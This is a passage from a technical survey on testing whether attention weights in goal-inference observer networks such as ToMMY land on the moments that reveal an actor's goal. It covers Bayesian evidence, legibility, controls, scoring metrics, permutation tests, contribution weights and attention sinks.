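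Uncertainty removed also has the drawback that it can be negative. If the posterior for A is 0.94 and the actor makes a turn typical of B, the posterior falls back to 0.80 and the uncertainty rises by 0.40 bits. This turn meets the definition of a revealing moment, since an ideal observer should revise its beliefs, but a rule that kept only events with a large reduction in uncertainty would leave it out.

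For a memory that holds finished episodes, evidence seems the better measure, because it doesn't depend on what the observer knew before the event. The reduction in uncertainty suits an observer that is following the current episode. In either case, a network can ignore some revealing moments and still predict well. The pick-up alone brings the posterior to 0.98, so a network that gave the turns no weight would predict almost as well. A fair score would therefore measure the total weight on all the revealing moments, without requiring that each one receive some.

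The prior also affects the ranking. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a prior inversely proportional to the cost of reaching each goal, which makes nearby goals more probable. If A were four times closer than B, its prior would be 0.8, and the three events would remove 0.40, 0.21 and 0.11 bits. The first turn would then rank highest, although the evidence in each event is unchanged.

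These numbers also depend on the model of the actor. The likelihood above assumes the actor knows where everything is. The actors in ToMMY's light rooms don't, so a turn made before any ball is in view may carry no information about colour. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) allows for this by computing costs from the state the actor believes it is in and inferring that belief along with the goal.

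*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (2021) points out that the softmax also accounts only for slips in single actions, not for actors that plan badly or pursue a mistaken goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model actors that plan a little, act and then plan again, and their observer can infer goals even when the actor fails or has to backtrack. Exact calculation is practical only with a short list of goals because, as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) explains, it requires simulating the actor's plans for every goal on the list.

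In simple mazes, people's judgments about an agent's goal closely match those of inverse planning. Baker and colleagues found that participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a model in which the agent's goal could occasionally change, and 0.82 with one in which it could not. But a crude rule that used only the agent's latest move reached 0.96. Most of the animations could not distinguish this rule from the changing-goal model, and the difference came from a few paths on which an early movement still mattered later. Comparisons of attention weights with an ideal observer should include such paths, because otherwise a model that attends only to recent moves may score well.

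In a simulator the designer knows the true probabilities, so a list of revealing moments should use them. An inverse planner that estimates them is not necessarily ideal, even if it uses Bayes' rule. Doering and colleagues treated their planner as an approximate upper limit on what any observer could achieve in their simulator, but it estimated each actor's preferences by counting past visits instead of using the true ones. Halfway along the path, it named the right destination out of 24 in 34.8 per cent of episodes, and their trained network did so in 36.3 per cent.

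### Measures from planning research

Researchers in robotics and automated planning have studied the same problem from the actor's side, asking how soon an actor's behaviour reveals its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility can conflict, though they seem similar. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For example, reaching straight for the right-hand of two neighbouring bottles is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either. The motion is more legible if the hand first swings out to the right.

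For a path $\xi$ with true goal $G^*$, Dragan and Srinivasa define legibility as a weighted average of the probability that an observer gives to the true goal along the way:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The function $f(t)$ gives early moments more weight; one choice is $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the length of the path. In a step-by-step version of this formula, the worked example scores 0.55 if A is the true goal. The path would have scored 0.90 if the actor had made both turns before entering the corridor, even though the events and the final posterior would be the same. The probability inside the integral rises at the revealing steps, so it can identify them, whereas legibility is a single score for the whole path. That score is useful for choosing test episodes, because a set with a wide range of legibility has revealing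 moments both early and late. A network that always gives the most attention to the same part of an episode then cannot pass the check by luck.

*Worst-case distinctiveness* describes the environment instead of the path. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines it as the greatest number of steps an actor can take along an optimal route to one goal while still on an optimal route to another. In the paper's example, an airport hall has one entrance and two gates. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the value is 4. A single barrier reduces it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

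Researchers can calculate this number from the floor plan before any actor moves or any network exists, so the attention weights cannot influence it. It is only a limit on how long the goal can stay hidden, because a passenger who turns after one step reveals the gate at that point. The definition also treats a goal as either ambiguous or certain, which makes sense only for actors that never take a wrong turn. The actor in the worked example sometimes does, so its first turn raises the posterior to only 0.80, whereas an optimal actor's would raise it to 1. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends the measure to actors that do not always follow the best route, and *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* adapts it to observers that see only part of the behaviour.

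Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, consider an actor that wants to hide its destination, such as a convoy escorting a public figure whom an assassin hopes to intercept. They call a step *truthful* if the real goal is more probable at that point than every other goal, and *deceptive* otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The *last deceptive point* is the deceptive step after which every step is truthful. In the worked example, the last deceptive point is the fourth corridor step, and the deception ends with the first turn.

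Unlike the first correct guess, this measure handles paths on which an actor briefly seems to head for its real goal, veers towards another and only later turns back. The first correct guess would mark the brief early move, whereas the last deceptive point marks where the real goal becomes the most probable and stays so. That change can require very little evidence, however. With two goals, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 is enough, and a large rise later in the episode would not change the result. The observer that Masters and Sardina go on to use also bases its probabilities only on the actor's present position. If an actor makes a revealing detour and then returns to its earlier position, the probabilities return to their earlier values, so this observer is a poor guide to a memory that has stored the detour.

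### Revealing events are often striking events

Attention may peak at the moment that reveals the goal even if the model hasn't learned what that moment reveals. The pick-up in ToMMY's task reveals the goal, but it is also rare and changes what is in the room. Since each episode contains only one pick-up, a network that gave extra weight to any pick-up, whatever the actor's reasons, would produce the same peak as one that had learned what pick-ups reveal.

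The problem is hard to avoid because actors often reveal their goals by doing something unusual. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments illustrate this with videos of a dot, a robot and a human arm. Viewers identified the target sooner and more reliably from the legible movements than from the predictable ones. The average scores were 6.75 and 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. Other viewers rated the legible movements of the dot and the human arm as further from what they expected. They did not do so for the robot, probably because they had no firm expectation of how it would move.

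A rare action may still reveal nothing about the goal. Plus Magazine's *Information is surprise* first measures surprise as the reciprocal of an event's probability, then takes the base-2 logarithm to express it in bits. An action that an actor performs once in 100 steps carries 6.6 bits of surprise. But if actors perform it equally often whatever their goal, it provides no evidence about the goal, because evidence depends on how the action's probability differs between goals.

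The control is therefore an event that is just as striking but carries no information about the goal. Suppose that in some episodes the door opens only for an actor holding a ball, and the red ball is the only one within reach. Every actor picks it up with probability 1, whatever its favourite colour, so the pick-up carries zero bits of evidence. At that step the picture is almost the same as in an episode where the actor chose red freely. Keeping the other balls visible behind a barrier makes the rooms look more alike, but some difference must remain because it determines whether the pick-up is informative.

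If free and forced pick-ups receive the same weight, the peak follows pick-ups in general. If the free ones consistently receive more, rarity and appearance cannot fully explain the peak. The comparison is fair only if forced pick-ups are about as common as free ones during training, and happen in the same room at about the same time. If forced pick-ups first appeared in the test, their unfamiliarity alone might affect the weights. Even if the weights are equal, the network may retrieve both kinds of pick-up and tell them apart using the stored values, which the weights do not show.

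The opposite test uses revealing events that don't look striking. In some of Baker and colleagues' mazes, the wall between the agent and the goals had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the agent passed up the short cut and walked round the wall, participants lowered their ratings for B well before it turned towards any goal. In the matching maze, the agent took exactly the same path but the wall was solid, so walking round it was not evidence against B. If a network's weights on those steps are higher when the gap is there, the movement itself cannot be the reason.

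Closeness to an object is another misleading cue, because an actor that passes near something it does not want looks, for a step or two, much like one that is about to arrive. Doering and colleagues tested robustness to such distractors by taking the moment when a pedestrian came nearest to a place it seldom wanted to visit and checking whether the network still ranked the true destination higher. They tested predictions, but the same moments can serve as controls for attention weights.

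## Extracting, plotting and scoring the weights

After listing the revealing moments, the analyst can run the trained observer on new episodes and record how much attention weight it gives each moment. A network produces too many weights to plot them all, so the analyst should choose the layer, head and query in advance, in the same plan as the list.

### Choosing which weights to record

The most relevant read is usually the one whose output goes into the prediction. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, provide some evidence for this from text classifiers built on BERT, which predict from the vector at one special position. They averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, used them to rank the words in each text, masked the highest-ranked words and measured how far the predicted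 probability fell. On sentences from film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 when they ranked words by attention from the special position, 0.098 by attention between the words themselves, and 0.070 at random.

For an observer, the equivalent of the special position is the query at the moment of prediction. ToMMY has ten queries, so the quantity to record is the overall weight of each past step, which includes the re-focusing weights. In the preference task, queries before and after the current episode's pick-up should be scored separately, because the observer needs the past only until the pick-up.

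With a transformer, the analyst also has to choose which heads to use. Averaging over all of them can hide a specialised one. If one head out of 48 puts 80 per cent of its weight on the pick-up and the others each put 1 per cent there, the average is 2.6 per cent. Picking the best head can suggest specialisation where there is none, because the highest of 48 scores will look good even if they differ only by chance.

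*Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) selects attention heads in language-model agents that carry a written record of an earlier task in their prompt. It uses prompts for which the passage the agent needs next is known, adds up each head's attention from the last token to that passage, and keeps the five heads with the highest totals. Disabling the top-scoring heads removed most of the benefit of the record, whereas disabling random heads had little effect. An analyst who copies this method should choose the heads on one set of episodes and score them on another, because scoring heads on the episodes used to select them will inflate the score.

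Weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. By the third layer, the vector at step 40 contains information that earlier layers copied from other steps, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on the event at step 40 alone. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, which traces the weight back to the original inputs. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) uses rollout on a network that learns to predict how an Atari game will continue. Rollout uses only the weights, so it cannot show what information the values contained.

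Some networks also discard most of the memory before reading it. *Towards mental time travel* (2021) describes an agent that divides its memory into chunks and, in each layer, reads in detail only the 16 chunks with the highest weights. The published weights come from before this cut, so more than 16 chunks have a visible weight. They show how the query ranks the whole memory, but only the weights from after the cut show which chunks can affect the output. If the pick-up is in the chunk that ranks 17th, the plot shows a noticeable weight for it even though the layer never reads it. The simplest solution is to save both sets of weights.

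### Combining episodes of different lengths

The average weight is 0.005 in a memory of 200 slots and 0.002 in a memory of 500, so averaging raw weights over both would give the shorter memory more influence. *Towards mental time travel* avoids this by dividing each weight by the average weight, and Hong and colleagues do the same by multiplying by the length of the prompt. The result is the *relative weight*, $n w_i$ for a memory of $n$ slots, which equals 1 everywhere if the read is uniform.

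The episodes also need a common time axis. If one actor picks up its ball at step 12 and another at step 45, averaging by step number turns two sharp peaks into two low bumps. Setting the pick-up as step zero in every episode and averaging the weights at each distance from it avoids this. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) aligns attention in language models this way, plotting it from ten positions before an earlier occurrence of the current word to ten positions after it. The zero point must be the event, not the highest weight, because curves aligned by their maxima peak at zero even if the weights are noise.

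Averaging attention weights can hide rare but important reads. Robine and colleagues published average attention maps for several games, along with a map for a single step of *Freeway*, a game about crossing a busy road. At that step, a car hits the player and pushes it back, and the network puts more weight than average on past states and rewards. An observer may likewise attend to the past pick-up at only a few moments in the current episode, and averaging over all query times would dilute the weights from those moments.

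### Heat maps, line plots and ranked lists

A heat map shows attention weights as colours, with the query time on one axis and the past time on the other. It is the only common plot that shows both whether and when a network attends to an event. *Attention or memory?* (2020) examines an agent in a T-shaped maze, where the place of the last reward is the best clue to the next one. The agent attended to the relevant information all the way to the junction, although one might expect it to look up the last reward only there. A heat map shows this as a continuous stripe. A single curve of the weights at the junction would not distinguish sustained attention from a look-up made only there.

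The colour scale can mislead, however. Eggen and colleagues scaled the colours of their image heat maps separately for each image, a common practice that makes a nearly flat read look as vivid as a concentrated one. Averages can mislead too. Hong and colleagues plot segments of memory against the agent's decisions, and an average over all decisions would miss a segment that the agent needed only once. They therefore treat a segment as weakly used only if both its average and its maximum are low.

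The vertical axis of a line plot serves the same purpose as the colour scale of a heat map, and starting it just below the lowest weight makes small differences look large. Nguyen and colleagues marked the peaks of ToMMY's reading weights with red dots. Even an almost flat curve has a highest point, so the dots are informative only if they gather in the same place more often than chance would produce.

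Ranked lists don't show how much the weights differ. The plots for ToMMY's false-belief task number the ten selected events in order of weight, even where the weights are almost equal. A top-ten list also doesn't show how much weight is on everything else.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The axis can start at zero, with a line marking the uniform weight, and all the heat maps can share one colour scale. The caption can state the total weight on the revealing moments. The examples can be chosen at random, as the two in *Towards mental time travel* were.

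### Peaks and weight mass

A memory with 300 slots shows how far a picture can diverge from the weight mass. Suppose that three slots hold revealing moments and have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the query, while the other 297 have a similarity of 0.3. The weight mass on the three is

$$M = \frac{3e^{0.9/\beta}}{3e^{0.9/\beta} + 297e^{0.3/\beta}} = \frac{3e^{0.6/\beta}}{3e^{0.6/\beta} + 297}$$

At a temperature of 1, $e^{0.6}$ is 1.82, and the mass is 5.47/302.47, or 1.8 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, $e^{6}$ is 403, and the mass is 1,210/1,507, or 80 per cent.

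| Quantity | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each revealing slot | 0.0060 | 0.268 |
| Weight of each other slot | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |
| Weight mass on the three revealing slots | 1.8% | 80% |
| Weight mass divided by the uniform share of 1% | 1.8 | 80 |
| Effective number of slots in the read | 299 | 12 |
| Height on a plot rescaled to its own minimum and maximum | 1 for the three, 0 for the rest | 1 for the three, 0 for the rest |

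Both rescaled plots have the same three peaks, but in the first case the network reads something close to the average of its whole memory, and in the second it reads mostly the three revealing moments. The effective number of slots, $e^H$, measures this difference, where $H = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$ is the entropy of the weights. It equals 300 for a uniform read and 1 if a single slot has all the weight. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanations, also uses entropy to measure how spread out the scores are. Without ToMMY's temperature, readers can judge which case is closer only from the numbers on the axis.

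The size of the memory has a similar effect. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the highest and lowest scores in a read differ by $\delta$, every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\beta} \;\le\; w_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The upper limit follows from replacing the slot's own score with the highest one and every score in the denominator with the lowest. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ stay the same, each weight must shrink towards zero as the memory grows. When Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread across its attention heads was 5.7. A head with that spread can put at most about 7 per cent of its weight on any one token in that file.

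In the example, a memory of 3,000 slots with the same three revealing moments would reduce the mass at a temperature of 0.1 from 80 to 29 per cent, and one of 30,000 slots to 4 per cent, although the query matches the revealing slots as well as before. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows the consequence in a card task, where the temperature that worked best for tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, and the best one for 32 cards failed from 256. A temperature that fell as the number of competing pairs grew worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. A drop in weight mass between short and long episodes therefore does not by itself show that the network has become worse at finding the revealing moments.

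### Scores over many episodes

The simplest score divides the weight mass on the set $R$ of revealing slots by the share that a uniform read would put there:

$$\text{relative mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} w_i}{|R|/n}$$

A relative mass of 1 means no preference. In the example it is 1.8 at the high temperature and 80 at the low one. At the low temperature, it rises to 288 when the memory is enlarged to 3,000 slots and to 388 at 30,000. The mass itself falls, but the relative mass rises because the uniform share falls faster. Both numbers are necessary because the relative mass alone doesn't show that most of the read now comes from other slots.

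If the list of moments includes how much evidence each one provides, the score can use those amounts instead of treating all moments equally. The graded score is $\sum_i w_i b_i$ divided by the average of the $b_i$, where $b_i$ is the absolute value of the evidence in slot $i$, in bits. In the previous section's worked example, a network that gave half its attention weight to the pick-up, a tenth to each turn and the rest to the corridor would score 2.3, compared with a maximum of 4.1.

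Other scores use only the order of the weights. *Top-k coverage* is the share of the revealing slots that are among the $k$ slots with the highest weights. A smaller $k$ makes the score stricter. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) sets $k$ at 10 to 50 per cent of the inputs, but with three revealing slots in 300, the top 10 per cent can include all three and 27 others. Setting $k$ to the number of revealing slots is stricter.

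The *area under the precision-recall curve* avoids the choice. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, applies it to scores like attention weights. The analyst lowers a threshold through the ranked weights and at each point computes the precision $P$, which is the share of the selected slots that are revealing, and the recall $R$, which is the share of the revealing slots selected so far. The usual estimate of the area is the *average precision*:

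$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

If the three revealing slots rank 10th, 20th and 30th out of 300, the precision is 0.1 at each of them, so the average precision is 0.1. A random order would score about 0.03 on average. The area under the ROC curve, a more familiar measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen revealing slot outranks a randomly chosen other slot, which here would be 0.94. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) warns that the area under the curve can be too optimistic when only a small part of the input is marked, as is usual with revealing moments.

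A rank score cannot replace the weight mass. In the example with cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the top-3 coverage and the average precision are perfect at both temperatures. These scores show whether the query can tell the revealing moments apart from the rest, but not how much of the read comes from those moments. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) makes a related point, describing the area under the curve as an upper limit on agreement with human marks, since it assumes the best possible cut-off.

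Each query time needs its own score. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), for example, computes the area separately for every word a model generates. The analyst can then average the scores within each episode and then across episodes, so that long episodes do not count more than short ones.

### Baselines

The first comparison is with uniform weights, and the relative mass already includes it. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) found a head in a transformer trained on protein sequences that put 64 per cent of its attention, counting only weights above 0.3, on sites where cells chemically modify the finished protein. These sites make up 0.8 per cent of positions, so the ratio is 80. Their threshold would exclude every weight plotted for ToMMY, the highest of which is 0.0026. They also left out tokens that mark the boundaries of a sequence, because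 heads often put weight there when there is nothing useful to retrieve.

The uniform share can change from step to step. The agent in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has a buffer for up to 32 recent steps and a four-slot summary of everything earlier. The summary's uniform share is 4/5 when the buffer holds one step and 4/36 when it is full. If the summary received half of the attention, that would be less than its uniform share in the first case and more than four times its uniform share in the second.

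A relative mass above 1 rules out an even spread of weight, but the network might give recent steps more weight regardless of what happens in them. To test this, the analyst can average the weights at each distance from the end of the past episode, over many episodes, and score this average curve as if it were the network's own weights. If the network's weights score no higher than the curve, timing alone can explain the result. Wang and colleagues make a similar correction when they subtract the average attention at the same position in the buffer.

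The same approach can score a rule that ranks slots by how rarely their action occurs, without using any information about goals. In ToMMY's preference task this rule would be nearly perfect, so the forced pick-ups described in the previous section are a better control there.

*Towards mental time travel* uses another control, comparing the weight on the same slot across different questions. Its agent learned words in four successive episodes, and the last test was unexpectedly on a word from the first. In the 93 of 100 runs in which the agent answered correctly, the memory of the first lesson received more weight in all four layers during that test than during the preceding one, which was on a different word. Fixed properties of the slot, such as its rarity or appearance, cannot explain the change. The equivalent for an observer is to compare a slot's weight for a query from a task where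 the actor's colour preference matters with its weight for a query from a task where it does not.

An untrained network with random parameters shows how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and the input, but it is a limited control. ToMMY's queries and keys come from two different LSTMs, and before training there is no reason for both to give similar events similar vectors. The baseline may therefore lack a peak that a network would acquire by learning to match similar situations, for whatever purpose.

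A network trained on shuffled goals deals with this more directly, but only if the shuffling is thorough. Scrambling only the labels for ToMMY's preference head is not enough, because the actor's next move still depends on which ball it wants, so training the other heads would still reinforce attention to the pick-up. A better control pairs each current episode with past episodes from an actor that has a randomly chosen preference but the same field of view. The network can then learn everything about past behaviour except that it reveals the present goal, so if the peak at the pick-up persists, it has another cause.

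This analysis needs to be repeated with several training seeds, the random numbers that set the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Two networks with equal accuracy may distribute their attention weights differently, so testing one network on more episodes doesn't show whether the result holds for others. Wang and colleagues trained each agent three times and computed confidence intervals for its performance by resampling both the seeds and the tasks. The same method can be used for attention scores.

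### Shifting the marked moments in time

A permutation test measures how often a score as high as the real one would occur if the marked moments were unrelated to the weights. Vig and colleagues compared their results with a version of the model with randomly shuffled attention weights. For behaviour over time, shuffling makes the test too easy to pass, because neighbouring steps have similar LSTM states and therefore similar weights.

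Suppose that a past episode has 100 steps, that the weights are high from step 35 to step 50, and that the revealing moments are steps 40, 41 and 42. Three steps chosen at random would all fall in the high region 0.3 per cent of the time, but a randomly placed block of three consecutive steps would do so 14 per cent of the time. The second figure is the appropriate one because the evidence is a single block of steps falling in a single high region.

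The test therefore shifts the marks. For each past episode, the analyst draws a random number of steps and moves all the marks forward by that amount, with marks that run off the end re-entering at the start. The weights stay where they are, and all the queries from one current episode use the same shifted marks. The analyst then recomputes the average score over all episodes and repeats the procedure $B$ times. If $b$ of the shifted scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

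$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

With 999 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. An analyst who tests 48 heads needs more repetitions, because the Bonferroni correction, which Vig and colleagues also applied, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, leaving about 0.001 for each.

The range of the shifts determines what the test can rule out. ToMMY's reading weights are higher throughout the first room, so marks shifted over the whole episode would often land in rooms with lower weights, and the real score could be significant only because the pick-up happens in the first room. Shifting the marks only within that room tests whether the pick-up receives more weight than the moments around it. To rule out a preference for a certain time, the analyst can swap marks between episodes, scoring each episode at the step where the actor in a different episode picked up its ball.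 In all of these versions, a small p-value does not mean a large effect, because even a relative mass of 1.05 could be significant with enough episodes.

### What a good score establishes

If the weight mass is high, exceeds every baseline in several training runs and passes the shift test, the analyst knows where the weights fall and that timing, rarity and the architecture do not explain why. The score cannot show that the network retrieved the actor's goal from those moments or used it, which is why Vig and colleagues call their own analyses "purely associative".

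A poor score doesn't settle whether the model uses the information, either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent attended only slightly more to its summary when only the summary still contained the evidence the agent needed. But when they replaced the summary with one from another task, the agent looked for the key where it had been hidden in that task.

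## Why a large weight need not mean that the event was used

Wang and colleagues' agent depended on a summary to which it gave little extra weight. Conversely, the weights can peak at the pick-up even though the prediction does not depend on it. Whether this happens depends on what the encoder wrote into the slot, the length and direction of the stored value, and whether later layers can get the same information by other routes.

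### Slots that hold other moments

If the actor picked up the red ball at step 45, the LSTM state stored for step 60 may still contain the ball's colour, and a read with all its weight on step 60 can return that colour. The plot would then peak while the actor was crossing the middle room, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the network had not used the pick-up. An analyst could also wrongly conclude that the network had used the pick-up, because a read that peaks at step 45 may return something the LSTM recorded earlier, such as how far the actor can see.

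In Bi-ToMMY, the values include backward states, so a slot can also contain information about events that come after it. For example, the value for step 10 may contain the colour of a ball that the actor picked up 35 steps later. The key for step 10 comes from the forward LSTM alone, so the pick-up cannot have attracted the weight to that slot, but the read can still return the colour.

Suppose a past episode has 100 steps and the forward LSTM retains the colour from step 45 to the end. Then 56 of the 100 slots contain the colour, and a uniform read puts 56 per cent of its weight on them. With backward states as well, all 100 slots could contain it. This may explain how ToMMY could work despite the nearly flat weights in its published plot.

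Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike an LSTM's states are. They trained text models on 12 datasets and calculated the *conicity* of the states $h_1, \dots, h_m$, which is their average cosine similarity to their own mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

The conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues describe the states as very similar, which fits the top of the range better than the bottom. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs, counting each vector with itself, is the square of the conicity, or 0.18 to 0.59 here.

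Similarity matters because the weights sum to 1. If each value is the common mean $\bar v$ plus an individual part $d_i$, the read is

$$r = \sum_i w_i(\bar v + d_i) = \bar v + \sum_i w_i d_i$$

The weights affect only the second term. If most slots contain the actor's favourite colour, $\bar v$ contains it too, and the read returns it whatever the weights are. In several of the text models, randomly shuffling the weights barely changed the output. These models also put a lot of weight on punctuation, which made up 11.0 per cent of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6 per cent of the attention. The researchers suggest that the states may summarise the whole text instead of the word at their position, in which case a full stop would be as useful to read from as any other token.

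But similar states do not always make the weights meaningless. In one of the datasets, the models read a short story in which, for example, Sandra goes to the garden, and then answer a question such as where Sandra is. The conicity was 0.56, but the models usually attended to the answer word, and erasing the few states with the highest weights was enough to change the answer. Looking up a colour in a past episode seems closer to this task than to judging a review.

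Mohankumar and colleagues also tried to make the weights more informative. One version of their LSTM removes from each state the part that points the same way as the average of the earlier states. Another adds a penalty for conicity during training, which reduced conicity by 71 to 93 per cent and lowered the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews to 3.1 per cent. Accuracy stayed similar on most datasets, but fell from 63.1 to 58.2 per cent on questions about news articles. This only partly solves the observer's problem, because states that point in different directions can still all contain the colour, and retraining produces a new network without explaining the old one.

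A more direct check is to train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict the actor's favourite colour from the value at each step. If the probe succeeds only near the pick-up, an attention peak there is informative. If it succeeds everywhere after the pick-up, the position of the peak is little evidence of where the colour information came from. Probe results can weaken the case that the network used the pick-up, but they can't prove that it did, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

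### Values that shrink or reverse a weight

A slot contributes its weight times its value, so a slot with a large weight can contribute little if its value is small. Suppose one slot has a weight of 0.7 and a value of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a value of length 1.0. Their contributions have lengths of 0.07 and 0.30, so the first slot has 70 per cent of the weight but only 19 per cent (0.07/0.37) of the summed lengths. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a more extreme case, in which a slot with a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 20 adds a vector of length 2. That is twice as much as a slot with all the weight and a value of length 1 would add.

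*Norm-weighted attention* corrects for this by measuring the length, or norm, of what each slot adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, derived it for transformers, where each value passes through a further matrix before it leaves the attention head. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the head's output and the new measure are

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O, \qquad \lVert \alpha_j f(x_j)\rVert = \alpha_j \lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

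Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned parameters. ToMMY has no matrix $W^O$ after its memory read, so the equivalent step is to multiply each value by the part of a prediction head's first layer that acts on it. Two stored states of equal length can have very different lengths after this multiplication.

The correction made a large difference when Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts. Many of BERT's heads put high weights on a marker that separates two passages. The marker's vectors were short where its weights were high, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it added little to the output. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. This may explain why researchers had earlier found that altering the weights on the marker barely changed BERT's predictions.

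Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. If an observer also gives common events shorter vectors, a plot of its attention weights will understate the contribution of a rare event such as a pick-up.

Length alone ignores direction. Two long values that point in opposite directions cancel, but norm-weighted attention counts both as large. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each slot moves the output in the direction it finally takes:

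$$c_j = \frac{\langle o,\; \alpha_j \tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = \alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

The vector $\tilde v_j$ is the value after multiplication by the output matrix, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The contributions sum to 1, and a slot with a negative contribution works against the final output. In the invented example below, the first number in each value is evidence for red and the second is evidence for blue.

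| Stored event | Weight | Value (red, blue) | Weight × value | Share of summed lengths | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the episode | 0.6 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.06, 0) | 11% | −15% |
| Actor picks up the red ball | 0.3 | (1, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 54% | 74% |
| Actor passes a blue ball | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.20) | 36% | 41% |

The read returns (0.24, 0.20). The first step has the most weight, but it slightly reduces the evidence for red.

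To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the values of selected tokens to zero in four language models. On school mathematics problems, removing the tokens with the highest contributions damaged the models' predictions more than removing those with the highest weights or norm-weighted attention. Removing the tokens with the lowest contributions did the least damage. Much of the improvement came from including direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variation in contributions among tokens after the first, while the weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83 per cent.

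*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) had already accounted for direction by measuring the distance between each value and the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that a distance does not show whether a value reinforces or opposes the output, and that distances do not add up to a meaningful total.

Contribution weights describe the output of one read, not the prediction, so they can also be large for an event that has no effect. If the layer after the read did not use the blue coordinate in the example, passing the blue ball would still have a contribution of 41 per cent but would not affect the prediction. Contribution weights also do not help when the slots are nearly identical. If every value is close to $\bar v$, each contribution is close to the corresponding weight, so the pick-up can have a high contribution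 even though any other slot would have supplied the same information.

### Attention sinks

Transformers often put a large part of their weight on the same few positions, called *attention sinks*, whatever the question. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. In 98 per cent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token frequently receives the most attention. The usual explanation is that the model must assign the weight to some position even when nothing in memory is relevant. An observer must do the same whenever the past contains nothing useful for the prediction.

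The clearest recent measurements come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten of these models on questions about a small object in a large picture. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside that object that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were spread evenly across its tokens. Seven of the models had strong sinks. The table gives figures for the layer where the sinks were strongest.

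| Model | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Length of sinks' contribution, relative to the output | Cosine between the outputs with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
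| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

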